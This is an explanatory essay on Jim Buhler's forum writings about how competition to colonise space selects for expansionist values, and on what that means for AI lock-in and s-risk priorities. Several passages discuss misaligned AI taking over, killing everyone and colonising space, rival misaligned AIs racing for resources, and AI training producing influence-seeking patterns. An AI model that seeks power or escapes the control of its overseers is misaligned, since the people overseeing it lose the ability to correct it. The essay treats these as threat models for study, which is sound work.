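# Jim Buhler on value selection and AI alignment priorities

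## Spring 2023: the argument that expansion selects values

Jim Buhler is a researcher who writes about which values will shape the long-term future and whether anyone alive today can predictably improve it. He publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In 2023, with funding from Existential Risk Alliance, he argued there that competition to colonise space favours some values over others. From 2025 he raised a more basic doubt about whether we can tell if any long-term priority does more good than harm. He now works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and has answered donors' questions about its Cross-Cause Fund in forum comments. Rethink Priorities launched the fund in May 2026 to pool donations and divide them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic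 risks.

Most of Buhler's readers are longtermists or have some sympathy with longtermism. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble, 2023) cites the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Bramble thinks this wording understates how radical the view is, because longtermists have such enormous stretches of time in mind. The usual argument for longtermism is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a small change in how their lives go could outweigh anything we do for the present.

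Longtermists worry about existential risks (X-risks) and s-risks. An X-risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which can occur without extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives the example of settlers who make other planets habitable and bring wild animals, which suffer there. AI affects both kinds of risk. An aligned AI pursues what its creators intend, and a misaligned one pursues other goals. But how good it is to prevent extinction or align an AI depends on what the survivors or creators go on to do, and therefore on what they value.

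### A forecast, not a verdict

Buhler's sequence *What values will control the Future?* opened on 24 March 2023 and had reached its fifth and last post by July. The first post, *Predicting what future people value*, asks what our descendants, or whoever else comes to control large parts of space, will care about. Buhler calls this kind of study "axiological futurism", a term he takes from the philosopher John Danaher. The study is descriptive, so predicting that ruthless expanders will control the future does not mean endorsing ruthlessness. One reader likened the project to moral philosophy, with future people's values as a guide to better ones. Buhler answered that evolution does not optimise for wisdom, and that we might want to foresee where values are heading to change their course.

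Buhler expected a sceptic to say that our descendants' values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict, so the research is a waste of time either way. He rejects both claims. Values have changed a good deal over history, and he sees no reason to think the change will stop with the present generation. (Psychologists use the term "end of history illusion" for people's tendency to admit that they have changed a lot but expect to change little from now on.) On whether values can be predicted, he points to earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how evolutionary pressure might eliminate compassionate values. When a reader asked what the field had achieved, Buhler conceded that nobody could yet speak of successful predictions, only of important considerations.

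### The thesis

The main such consideration is the subject of the third post, Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (May 2023). "Grabby" here means inclined to expand and take resources quickly. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and spread, since resources help with nearly everything.
2. Values still differ in how strongly they favour expansion. An agent that prizes spreading for its own sake will colonise more, or more efficiently, than one that hates to be the cause of "space pollution".
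3. Agents that favour expansion more will, all else equal, expand more.
4. So, all else equal, the values most conducive to expansion will end up controlling the most resources.

A population can shift towards grabby values even if every individual keeps their original values, because those with grabby values acquire more territory and leave more successors. The conclusion concerns shares of resources rather than how many people or civilisations hold a given view, so a thousand planets whose inhabitants never leave home count for little beside one expanding empire.

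Buhler separates two levels at which expansion can select values. Selection between civilisations favours societies with grabbier values, because they get more territory than the others. Selection within a civilisation works on the groups and individuals inside it, and here Buhler draws on Hanson's 1998 paper about interstellar colonisation. As settlers move outward from star to star, some stay at each stop to build and others push on at once. Those who push on reach the next stars first, and their descendants face the same choice. Hanson argued that after enough rounds, the colonists at the front will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge", provided that the front is far enough from the origin and nobody holds property rights in the unclaimed places ahead.

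Buhler thinks selection has much more opportunity to act within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation's values become fixed early on (value lock-in), in which case only selection between civilisations remains. He credits Hanson with the point and does not explain why it holds. A plausible reason is that groups inside a civilisation can repeatedly split, copy one another, compete and replace one another, so small advantages compound.

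A worked example, which is not Buhler's, shows how much a small difference in growth can matter. Two groups start with equal resources. One grows by 2.0% per period. The other spends a little of its effort on something besides growth and grows by 1.9%. After *n* periods, the ratio of the faster group's resources to the slower group's is (1.02/1.019)^*n*. After 100 periods the ratio is about 1.1, which hardly anyone would notice. After 5,000 periods it is about 135, and the slower group holds less than 1% of the total without having lost a war or given up its principles.

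The example's dramatic result depends heavily on the exact gap between the growth rates. If the slower group grows by 1.999%, the ratio after 5,000 periods is only about 1.05. Also, nothing physical grows by 2% for that long, because the total would have to increase by a factor of about 10^43. The arithmetic applies better to a fixed stock of resources that changes hands, where the ratio can keep changing even though the total does not.

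In a comment on Buhler's July post, *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023), a reader asked why we have not already reached an equilibrium, given how long selection pressures have existed. Buhler's answer comes from a 2009 essay in which Hanson calls our era "the Dream Time". On this view, people today hold varied and often impractical values because those in rich countries can survive while valuing pretty much whatever they want, so little selection on values takes place. Buhler expects this to end, especially if humanity starts to colonise space, and he suspects that advanced AI would speed up the selection.

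### Would a moral truth stop it?

Buhler had already argued in April, in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, against many longtermists' hope that any sufficiently advanced civilisation will discover what is objectively right and act on it. If that happened everywhere, values would converge, leaving no differences for selection to act on. The post's original title was about whether the moral truth *matters*, but he changed it a day later because it sounded like a claim about ethics. He has some sympathy for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and argues only that we should not count on our successors to follow them.

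He argues that seven conditions must hold for that to happen. There must be a moral truth, and it must be possible to find and recognise it. The agents must find something they take to be it, accept it even where it is deeply counterintuitive, and be right about it. Then they must succeed in acting on it and never drift from it. He gives no probabilities, but if each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, the chance of all seven holding would be only about 21%.

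Acceptance may be the step that people most easily take for granted. Humans can know a moral fact without caring about it, and presumably other minds can too. The Center on Long-Term Risk also makes this point, using the example of the many brilliant people who know what suffering their meat causes and eat it anyway.

Even if many agents did clear all seven hurdles, Buhler expects them to fall behind. He imagines that Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which involves both something good to promote and something bad to avoid, while France just wants to occupy as much territory as possible. The Danes must divide their effort between fast expansion and "colonization safety", his term for making sure they end up producing the right things. They might even conclude that they should stay at home. The French can put everything into expansion and weapons. This disadvantage would disappear if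 the moral truth happened to be close to "expand as much as you can", but Buhler sees no reason to expect truer moral theories to be more competitive.

Wei Dai replied on the forum that a civilisation may be unable to become very powerful without being able to "do philosophy" and be moved by the results. He argued that philosophy gave the West logic and science, and that the same faculty might lead to moral truths. If so, the seven steps are not independent, since whatever makes a civilisation powerful would also carry it through most of them. Buhler said that he had not seriously considered this and that it made him update. He granted that great capability might take care of steps three to seven, but it does not affect the first two, which are that a moral truth exists and that it can be discovered. He also thought Dai's argument works only if the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost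 any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is almost completely false.

That answer seems right, but it makes his position weaker than the list of seven suggests. On the same illustrative figures, two uncertain steps at 80% each give 64%, rather than the 21% for seven. Another reader objected that agents can fall well short of perfect obedience to the moral truth and still let it influence them in ways that matter, as humans sometimes do. Buhler agreed. His case is therefore a reason not to be confident that the future will be good because morality is discoverable, but it does not show that moral insight will have no effect.

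### True, but how strong?

Buhler calls the selection thesis "trivially true" but says in the same conclusion that he is pretty uncertain how much the effect matters. These claims are compatible because premises two and three, which are close to truisms, establish only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how much values differ in grabbiness, how long the competition lasts, and what else shapes the future. The differences could shrink because agents with gentler goals could colonise first and pursue those goals later, as Carl Shulman argued in 2012.

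Readers found other reasons to doubt that the effect is large. A reader who signs as CMD commented on Buhler's July post that we shouldn't be very confident that any single factor will be the main driver of the long-term future until someone has shown that it explains a good part of the past. CMD added that strong and fairly uniform selection pressure, in biology and in culture, has produced surprisingly diverse results. Charlie Guthmann replied that this diversity may not matter here, because even species as different as crabs and lions are nearly all selfish or care at most about close relatives, and selfishness is the kind of trait at issue. This reply helps Buhler's argument somewhat, because one trait is easier to predict than a whole way of life.

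A commenter on the moral-truth post raised what seems to be the most damaging objection to the Hanson part of the argument. The commenter pointed out that Hanson's pressure acts at the frontier, while in the very long run the great majority of a civilisation's population will live in the interior. These people may descend from fast expanders without being under the same pressure themselves, and conditions in the interior may reward long-term survival and sparing use of materials. Buhler replied that he was not sure what to say and needed to think and read more. The thesis still holds, since frontier people do get the new territory first, but it is much less informative about who will control the old territory a million years later.

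The speed of light poses a separate problem for selection between civilisations. One reader commented on the thesis post that with a good enough engine, such as one powered by small black holes, even a slightly grabby civilisation would spread at close to light speed, so an extremely grabby one could barely go faster. Buhler called this a very good point, said he had not thought about whether it should be the main crux, and referred the reader to a discussion he was having with the writer Magnus Vinding.

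A rough geometric calculation, again not Buhler's, supports the reader. Suppose two civilisations start at the same moment and spread outward as spheres, one at 99% of light speed and the other at 98%. Ignoring the expansion of the universe and any collision between them, volume grows with the cube of speed, so the faster one holds about 3% more space, even after a billion years. A civilisation that expands at half the speed of light ends up with roughly an eighth of the fastest one's volume, and one that never leaves home ends up with practically nothing.

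Selection at this level would therefore remove the civilisations that do not expand, or expand slowly, and barely distinguish between the rest. Olson (2014), who modelled how expanding life would spread through the cosmos, similarly assumed that aggressive expanders will tend to dominate the universe's resources and that technology will permit sustained travel at near light speed. These are inputs to his model, so they provide little evidence for Buhler's thesis, though they show that another researcher has made similar assumptions.

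Civilisations might not all travel that fast. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) works out limits on very fast settlement from the energy and matter that probes need and from the danger of hitting interstellar dust. Speed therefore takes resources, and civilisations could differ in how much they are willing to use for it. Sandberg also found that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. A modest lead could thus become a total one, which is a reason to doubt that selection within a civilisation will be mild. But the group with more resources need not be the one more eager to expand. Sandberg also found that it is better to expand slowly nearby first in order to go far and fast later, so patience may be one of the grabbiest traits.

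## From April 2023: whether AI would stop the selection

Advanced AI might stop the selection by leaving only one competitor. Early value lock-in would end selection within a civilisation. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* counts lock-in as early if it comes before grabby values have had time to win there. Without early lock-in, Buhler expects something like transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) to make this selection "particularly fast and strong".

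He spends little time on why AI would have this effect. He refers to Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher who coined the term "value erosion". Dafoe argues that rivals in a hard race cut corners on safety, and can likewise give up anything else they care about if it slows them down.

AI could end the competition or speed it up, depending on whether it is aligned and whether anyone locks in values early. Buhler never lists the four resulting cases together.

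| Case | Whose values spread | Does selection still act? | Does Buhler discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, early lock-in | Those of whoever controls the AI at lock-in | Only between civilisations | Briefly, in a comment |
| Misaligned AI, early lock-in | The AI's own | Only between civilisations | No, inferred from his premises |
| Correctable AI, overseers still competing | More and more, those of the grabbiest overseers | Within and between civilisations | Yes, in two scenarios |
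| Several misaligned AIs competing | More and more, those of the grabbiest AIs | Within and between civilisations | No, inferred from his premises |

### Values fixed early

If an AI is aligned, a great deal depends on who builds it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, commented under the thesis post as kokotajlod. He guessed that selection within civilisations is fairly weak and selection between them extremely weak. He cited our own civilisation, where the people "gunning for control of AGI" seemed to him grabbier than average, but not drastically so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any task a human can.) He thought even this difference could reverse if the US government nationalised the AGI projects. Buhler agreed, on the assumption that the AI's values stay fixed forever after deployment. Kokotajlo was not sure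 he was making that assumption.

This kind of lock-in preserves the result of an earlier contest for control of the AI. In a later comment, collected in *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo expects the character and decisions of an AI lab's chief executive to affect the outcome more than those of the US president, because he thinks powerful AI will come soon and improve fast. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a review of such contests, describes a series of almost winner-takes-all races and filters that narrow the values of whoever ends up shaping a space-faring civilisation. Some selection for grabbiness could therefore happen before lock-in, but it is hard to say how much from one civilisation and one observer's impression of the people involved.

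A civilisation with fixed values may still have to compete with others, and it can no longer drop values that turn out to be a handicap. One commenter imagined that reaching the limits of technology requires covering half of one's planets with computer chips. A civilisation that abhors doing this would not reach those limits and would lose to those that did. But if many routes lead to the same technology, it could take another one. The commenter suggested looking for precedents to see which is closer to the truth.

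A misaligned AI would keep its creators' values only to the extent that training happened to pass some of them on. Will Aldred raised this possibility in a comment on the thesis post. His model starts with every possible set of values being equally likely, then adds the pressures that change those odds. Natural selection favours values that help genes spread, cultural evolution has less predictable effects, and civilisations that destroy themselves or never expand are eliminated. Aldred thinks misaligned AI would probably undo some of this selection, because its values would be closer to a random draw from all possible values. Buhler liked the breakdown and linked to it in a footnote, but did not work out its implications for his thesis.

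An example with invented numbers illustrates how AI could undo "some" of the selection. Suppose 80% of the civilisations that survive these pressures hold grabby values, but only 40% of misaligned AIs do. If half of those civilisations lose control to such AIs, the overall share with grabby values falls to 60%.

The 40% may well be too low, though. If, as Buhler himself assumes, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources, an AI with randomly drawn goals would probably expand too. A random draw would more reliably lose the particular values evolution gave humans, such as attachment to family.

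Training may also select for some values. Buhler cites a 2019 scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which machine learning produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their influence. In another thread, Kokotajlo compared AIs to octopuses that people breed and train to predict text from the internet. The octopuses would become far more human-like than wild ones, but he expects the values of comparable AIs to be alien enough to put humanity in deep trouble. Both views are compatible with Aldred's claim, since he wrote only that the values would be closer to random. But they could still be far from random, and in Christiano's scenario the remaining bias favours expansion.

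### Values that keep competing

Buhler's main answer to Kokotajlo was that lock-in might not happen. He could imagine a very "corrigible" AI, one whose overseers can still correct it and change its values. The overseers' own values would then keep evolving, perhaps faster. Kokotajlo replied that such selection probably works only if "lots of diverse agents" compete for a long time, so that the successful ones can reproduce more or gain more influence. He thought the current competition over AI created only fairly weak pressure of this kind and asked what would strengthen it.

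Buhler answered with a simplified world that contains two types of AI creators. Pure grabbers value expansion more or less for its own sake. Safe grabbers favour it only if it happens safely, whatever "safe" turns out to mean. The AI has no commitment to a compromise between them and helps each group roughly in proportion to its size. He saw two ways this could go:

- **Separate groups.** The pure and safe grabbers race each other into space. All else equal, the pure grabbers win, for the same reason that Buhler expects AI labs that optimise for capabilities to beat labs that optimise for safety.
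- **Infiltration.** The safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer. They slow it down, so the project gradually gets rid of them. The few who keep both their values and their place are those who do not push very hard for safety.

The infiltration scenario is more interesting because it doesn't require conquest and could happen inside a single company. Buhler added that we can infer little from today's weak selection, since nobody has begun a serious race to colonise space and those who might want to join one are busy with the race to AGI.

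This explains why the pressure might grow later, but it only partly answers Kokotajlo. Two groups are not "lots of diverse agents", and Buhler does not estimate how long the race would have to last. AI might supply the missing conditions. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* points out that digital minds might be easy to copy and modify, which would let them evolve rapidly under uncontrolled competition. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) notes that computer hardware can send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons, so power could change hands many times within a human lifetime. Competition that would otherwise take a long time might then take only a few years.

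Other considerations support Kokotajlo's view. The introduction to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, describes a future in which a few superintelligent minds "will effectively control everything", which would leave very few competitors. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that values might largely stop outcompeting one another if people could easily align AI with any goal and such AIs were equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. The safe grabbers' AI would then expand about as well as the pure grabbers' AI.

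Much therefore depends on whether the safe grabbers can put off acting on their concerns until after the race. A group that wants to build happy societies can claim the territory first and build later, but one that worries about harm done during the expansion cannot wait. Buhler's two scenarios apply best to the second kind of concern.

Developers now seem to aim for something like the correctable case. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of the models' other aims during the current phase of AI development. On Buhler's premises, this would leave the overseers' values open to selection, though he does not apply them to this case himself.

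Buhler does not discuss competition among several misaligned AIs. In a footnote to his reply, he suggests that a space race will happen, or be worth running, only if AGI is roughly aligned and correctable and nobody has locked in its values. This seems too strong. His thesis does not require the competitors to be human or to have human overseers, and misaligned AIs with rival goals would have much the same reason to race. Those that put the most into growth would gain on the rest, even if no AI ever changed its goals.

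The AIs could avoid this by making a deal. Some writers expect AGIs to cooperate easily by showing one another their code and committing themselves to agreements. Assadi doubts the case for this is strong enough to justify much confidence, because the code of a large neural network might be no clearer to the AI than our brains are to us. Code is hard to read even when humans write it. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write honest-looking software that would cheat when checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

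### Could anyone lock values in?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make lasting lock-in technically feasible. An institution could store a detailed record of its values, possibly including whole minds that it could consult, and keep copies in many places. It could protect its computations by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of machines, so even an enormous computation needs only modest duplication. The institution could give its work to AIs that share its values and do not age or die. To guard against value drift, it could restart an AI from its original state for each hard decision, brief several copies in different ways and let them debate the answer.

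If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. It would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving to settle empty parts of space. Preventing that settlement would close the frontier on which Hanson's version of the selection argument depends.

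They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less certain that people could build AI that has the intended goals and keeps them, but they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are especially confident that one could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, partly because a society can avoid changes in its values fairly easily if it gives up economic growth and technological progress. But on Buhler's premises, a stagnant civilisation would lose space to any other that kept expanding, so selection between civilisations would work against this easiest form of lock-in.

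Their definition of lock-in is also weaker than Buhler's argument needs. They define global value lock-in as a situation in which powerful actors hold a much smaller range of values than they might have held, and have become very unlikely to leave it. Several AIs with different permanent goals could meet this definition while their shares of resources kept shifting. Selection within a civilisation would end only if there were a single winner or an agreement that kept the shares stable.

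Their case is weaker for misaligned AI, because they leave aside whether stable institutions could exist after an AI takeover. Copying and error correction would work for a misaligned AI too. But if its makers could not give it the goals they intended, it might have similar trouble passing its own goals to its successors.

These claims are about what is feasible, which Finnveden and colleagues distinguish from what is likely. They accept that one could reasonably argue that Darwinian pressure will probably shape the future. But they also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a state that is almost impossible to leave, a society that lasts long enough will probably enter one. With an illustrative chance of 0.1% a year, the probability exceeds 99% after 5,000 years.

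But Buhler's condition is about *early* lock-in. If grabby values needed 500 years to win, the same yearly chance would give only about a 39% probability that lock-in came first. A later lock-in would preserve the winners' values. Assadi similarly argues that if competition has already changed what people value, a later chance to stop it and choose the future comes too late to undo the change.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent such a future. If nothing else could, the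 probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are absent. Assadi gives no figures, but as an illustration, if each had a 70% chance of arising given that the others had not, the probability would be at least 2.7%. At 50% each, it would be at least 12.5%. These figures assume that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first. Preventing competition for a while may not be enough, since even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left.

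In a later forum comment, Buhler raised the possibility that genuine lock-in is either very unlikely or nearly unavoidable whatever we do, and that in either case it could be very hard for us to affect the far future. He did not offer this as a forecast. The feasibility arguments do not rule out either case, and the argument from a fixed yearly chance gives some support to the view that lock-in is nearly unavoidable. But even if it is, which values get locked in could still be open. "Persistent Path-Dependence" discusses how early events might have such lasting effects. The essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

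## July 2023: the case for giving s-risks more priority

In the fourth post of his sequence, published on 10 July 2023, Buhler argued that if competition shapes which values spread, concern for suffering may be among the first to lose out. He called this post probably the most important in the sequence, and named the effect the "upside-focused colonist curse". He expects a race to colonise space to favour "upside-focused" agents, who care much more about creating good things than about avoiding bad ones.

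### Two groups and a penalty

Buhler imagines two groups competing for a planet, a solar system or something larger. One has "humane values" and so likes pleasure and dislikes suffering, while the other consists of "positive utilitarians", who like pleasure and dislike nothing. The humane group predicts that if it expanded without watching for side effects, it would cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value. This ratio, x/10, is its disvalue penalty, which is the disvalue an agent expects to cause, judged by its own values, in producing the most value it can. The positive utilitarians might cause just as much suffering, but they do not count it as disvalue, so their penalty is 0.

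Buhler scales the units so that one unit of value makes up for one unit of suffering. If x is 2, the humane group still comes out 8 units ahead for every 10 units of value it creates, so it wants to expand but would also like to reduce x. If x is 12, it would rather not expand at all than expand carelessly. In both cases, unlike the positive utilitarians, it has a reason to stop and think.

He compares the penalty to the "alignment tax", the extra time, money and lost performance involved in building an AI that is aligned rather than one that merely works. A larger burden makes it harder to win the race. The humane group corresponds to people working on AI safety, and the positive utilitarians to people working on AI capabilities. The comparison is slightly loose, because the disvalue penalty measures how much suffering a group expects to cause rather than what it would give up to prevent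 that suffering. A group with a large penalty would hardly fall behind if it could easily prevent the suffering.

Anyone who dislikes something has some penalty. Buhler's example is Bob, who values buildings and hates trees. Bob's expansion could still produce trees, through an error in passing on his values or a conflict with another power. But suffering is harder to avoid than trees. Negative reinforcement may be useful for many tasks. Pleasure and suffering are much closer to each other than buildings and trees are, so a small mistake is more likely to produce the wrong one. Technology that lets people create more value might also empower sadists. A humane civilisation could use its reach to relieve suffering that others cause, but Buhler thinks it is far easier to cause suffering than to reduce the suffering other civilisations cause.

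### Could the humane group expand first?

The humane group might claim the territory first and deal with suffering later. Carl Shulman made the general case for this strategy in 2012, using two imaginary civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could travel at close to maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy.

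Keeping this goal would barely slow the Eudaimonians' expansion. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI, astronomical data and a great deal of technical knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the data, and Shulman supposed that they might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is negligible compared with random delays such as meteorite impacts. The gap could not grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach. Error-correcting codes would protect the instructions from the copying mistakes that drive biological evolution.

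Buhler finds some of these assumptions poorly supported but takes the argument seriously. He accepts that it works fairly well for positive utilitarians, but he thinks that a group trying to prevent suffering cannot put everything off, even if it is patient:

- **Conflict.** The group has to work out how to avoid disastrous conflicts before it meets other powers.
- **Suffering subroutines.** Computer processes that can suffer might be useful during colonisation itself, so the harm would already have happened by the time the group turned to it.
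- **Value drift.** If the group's values drift, or someone malicious hacks them, the result could be far worse for the humane group than for one that has nothing to fear from suffering. It therefore has more reason to invest in protection early.

He adds that people who care about suffering today tend to be sceptical about colonising space, and that they may mind causing suffering more than failing to prevent it. Either attitude would make them slower to colonise. His argument holds even if only some of these points are right.

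The subroutines are the clearest case of harm that cannot wait, but the amount of harm matters. In the comments on Shulman's essay, someone raised a similar worry about sentient probes, and the reply was that probes consist largely of fuel, propulsion and shielding, with little room for computation. If the harm is similarly small, a humane group might accept some suffering on the way, expect to make up for it many times over, and race at full speed. A group that refuses to trade suffering for happiness could not do this. So the curse is probably much stronger against values that put preventing suffering above everything else than against ordinary humane values.

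The positive utilitarians also have reasons to be careful. Charlie Guthmann pointed out in a comment on Buhler's post that expanding "like crazy" could lock in a poor way of turning resources into happiness. In a war, they would also lose things they value. The groups may therefore differ less than the contrast between x/10 and 0 suggests.

The humane group could also join the positive utilitarians and push for caution from inside, but Buhler expects that the most cautious would gradually be pushed out, as in his infiltration scenario for AI creators.

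Another reader, dotsam, passed on an argument by the physicist David Deutsch that a society can keep making progress only if it values tolerance, truth and criticism. Such a society would correct its moral errors as well as its scientific ones, so it would either care about reducing suffering or have a good moral explanation for not doing so. Humane values may therefore have an advantage, but a civilisation could presumably encourage criticism of its engineering and allow much less criticism of how it treats the minds it uses.

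Joe Carlsmith has since returned to Shulman's question in a talk about the world after AGI. He argues that even if people solve technical alignment, good values, including the prevention of suffering, may be inherently less competitive than "locust-like" values centered on growth and power for their own sake. One commenter guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, and thought serious precautions would be necessary unless defenders had a large enough advantage in space combat.

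### A way for the losers to win

Will Aldred suggested that the civilisations most opposed to suffering might be the grabbiest after all, "albeit in a self-sacrificial way". Physicists have considered whether our universe might be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable for now but does not have the lowest possible energy. If someone could push a small region into a lower-energy state, the change would spread outwards at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Aldred thought that some advanced civilisations might do this to prevent suffering, and nobody could stop them.

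He also considered a more cooperative version in which neither side would win outright. Suffering-focused civilisations might estimate what share of the cosmos has values like theirs, then decide with a random number generator whether to trigger the decay, so that they destroyed only a corresponding share.

Buhler replied that he had not really thought about this and knew nothing about how vacuum decay works. He was more confident that, within a civilisation, selection for "decay-conducive values" would be more complex and fragile than steady selection for upside-focused ones. That seems right, but Aldred's scenario requires only a single group with the technology and the motive, however few resources it controls, rather than selection across a civilisation. The scenario therefore depends mainly on whether physics permits it and whether anyone would choose it. Guthmann noted that the choice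 would depend on how agents weigh pleasure against pain and whether they think it worse to cause harm than to allow it.

### If humanity does not colonise space

The curse affects the value of preventing extinction because other civilisations might take the space that humanity leaves. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that colonisation by another species from Earth, or by aliens, would probably be worse than colonisation by our descendants. Our descendants are more likely to share the values we would hold after careful reflection, because those values probably depend partly on human culture and brains.

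The chance that others will colonise space if we do not can change the minds of people who expect the future to be bad. Let *p* be that chance, *H* the value of colonisation by our descendants, and *A* the value of colonisation by others. Preventing extinction is then worth *H* − *pA*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who is pessimistic about human colonisation, and Chris, who is optimistic. To use invented figures, suppose Ana puts *H* at −10, *A* at −20 and *p* at 60%. Preventing extinction is worth −10 + 12 = 2 to her, so she should favour it even though she expects humanity to do more harm than good.

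Buhler thinks the comparison probably holds in small futures, where nobody expands much. In the largest ones, he expects both humans and aliens to have been selected for grabby values and to care little about suffering. If *A* equals *H*, preventing extinction is worth only (1 − *p*)*H*. For Ana that is −4, so she loses her reason to want humanity to survive. If Chris puts *H* at +10, preventing extinction is worth +4 to him, instead of the +10 it would be worth if space would otherwise stay empty.

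Buhler attaches two conditions. The first is that sentience is common among civilisations, so that grabby aliens are no less likely than grabby humans to value things like pleasure. The second is that we are impartial and don't care more about a good thing just because humans created it. He fully endorses impartiality but is less sure that sentience is common, so he grants that humans might be somewhat more likely than aliens to spread pleasure. He also grants that if colonisation would be good, it is better for humanity to do it now than for aliens to do it much later.

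Maxime Riché tried to quantify this in 2025, in a sequence of posts that includes *The Convergent Path to the Stars*. The opening post, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, separates two questions: how much of humanity's share of space other civilisations would take, and how much value they would create with it. Riché's best estimate, based on Tristan Cook's 2022 model of how common space-faring civilisations are, is that others would take at least 84% of the resources humanity left. A more conservative estimate of 64% is based on Finnveden's 2019 model.

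Both figures depend on some form of evidential decision theory, on which you should treat your choice as evidence about the choices of others like you. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of you facing the same decision. A universe crowded with civilisations has more of these copies, so Riché gives it more weight. For example, suppose a universe with one copy of us is as likely as one with a hundred, but crowding leaves each of the hundred only a tenth as much space. The crowded universe then gets ten times the weight of the other, or about 91% of the total. On causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice causes, Riché gives upper bounds of 50% using Cook's model and 1% using Finnveden's. The 84% therefore depends at least as much on the choice of decision theory as on the number of aliens.

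The figure could also be too low, since Earth has perhaps one or two billion habitable years left in which another species could take our place, or too high, if resources decay before others arrive. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord, who disagree on this. MacAskill thought one could reasonably put a 90% probability on another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and the same on aliens settling the systems we would have settled. Ord thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

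Riché guesses that other civilisations would create at least 90% as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would. Multiplying 84% by 90% gives about 75%, so human extinction would lose only about a quarter of the value of humanity's expansion. For an impartial longtermist, this would make preventing extinction from nuclear war or engineered pandemics about 75% less valuable, though the benefits to people alive today would not change.

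The 90% is speculative, and CMD had already questioned the reasoning behind such figures in 2023. CMD argued that Buhler's conclusion requires selection to be strong and also to push civilisations with very different starting points towards similar values. CMD objected that strong selection on Earth has produced diverse results. Guthmann replied, and CMD agreed, that the values need to be similar only on average. Suppose a human victory would be worth 2, one alien species' victory 1, and another's 3. If we have no idea which aliens would replace us, the expected value is 2 with or without humanity.

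So diversity alone does not restore the case for preventing extinction. We would also need some reason to think humans are better than average, and we have only one civilisation to judge from. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the same opening post, notes that humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes and partly to animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms.

### If a misaligned AI does

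In a footnote, Buhler exempts some cases of AI takeover from his argument. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would leave space open to aliens, but a misaligned AI might kill everyone and then colonise space itself. The AI could gather resources and prevent other civilisations from emerging. It could also obstruct grabby aliens and force them to accept moral compromises, when they could otherwise have filled our part of the universe with whatever they valued.

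Brauner and Grosse-Holz also treat AI takeover separately. They think a misaligned AI would probably colonise space and might create many digital minds as tools without caring about their welfare. In their view, colonisation inspired by human values would be better according to nearly all moral views, so pessimists like Ana have an extra reason to work on alignment.

Buhler's premises complicate this. If selection also leaves grabby humans with little concern for suffering, the AI's indifference to suffering would not distinguish it from them. The main difference would be whether the AI valued anything good. His condition about sentience is harder to accept here, because an AI with unintended goals may have no interest in pleasure.

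A forum user asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose was fairly similar to letting another civilisation take over. Riché's calculations treat the two very differently, assuming that a misaligned AI creates nothing of value while aliens may use their resources well. An expanding AI therefore takes space from civilisations that might have done some good with it.

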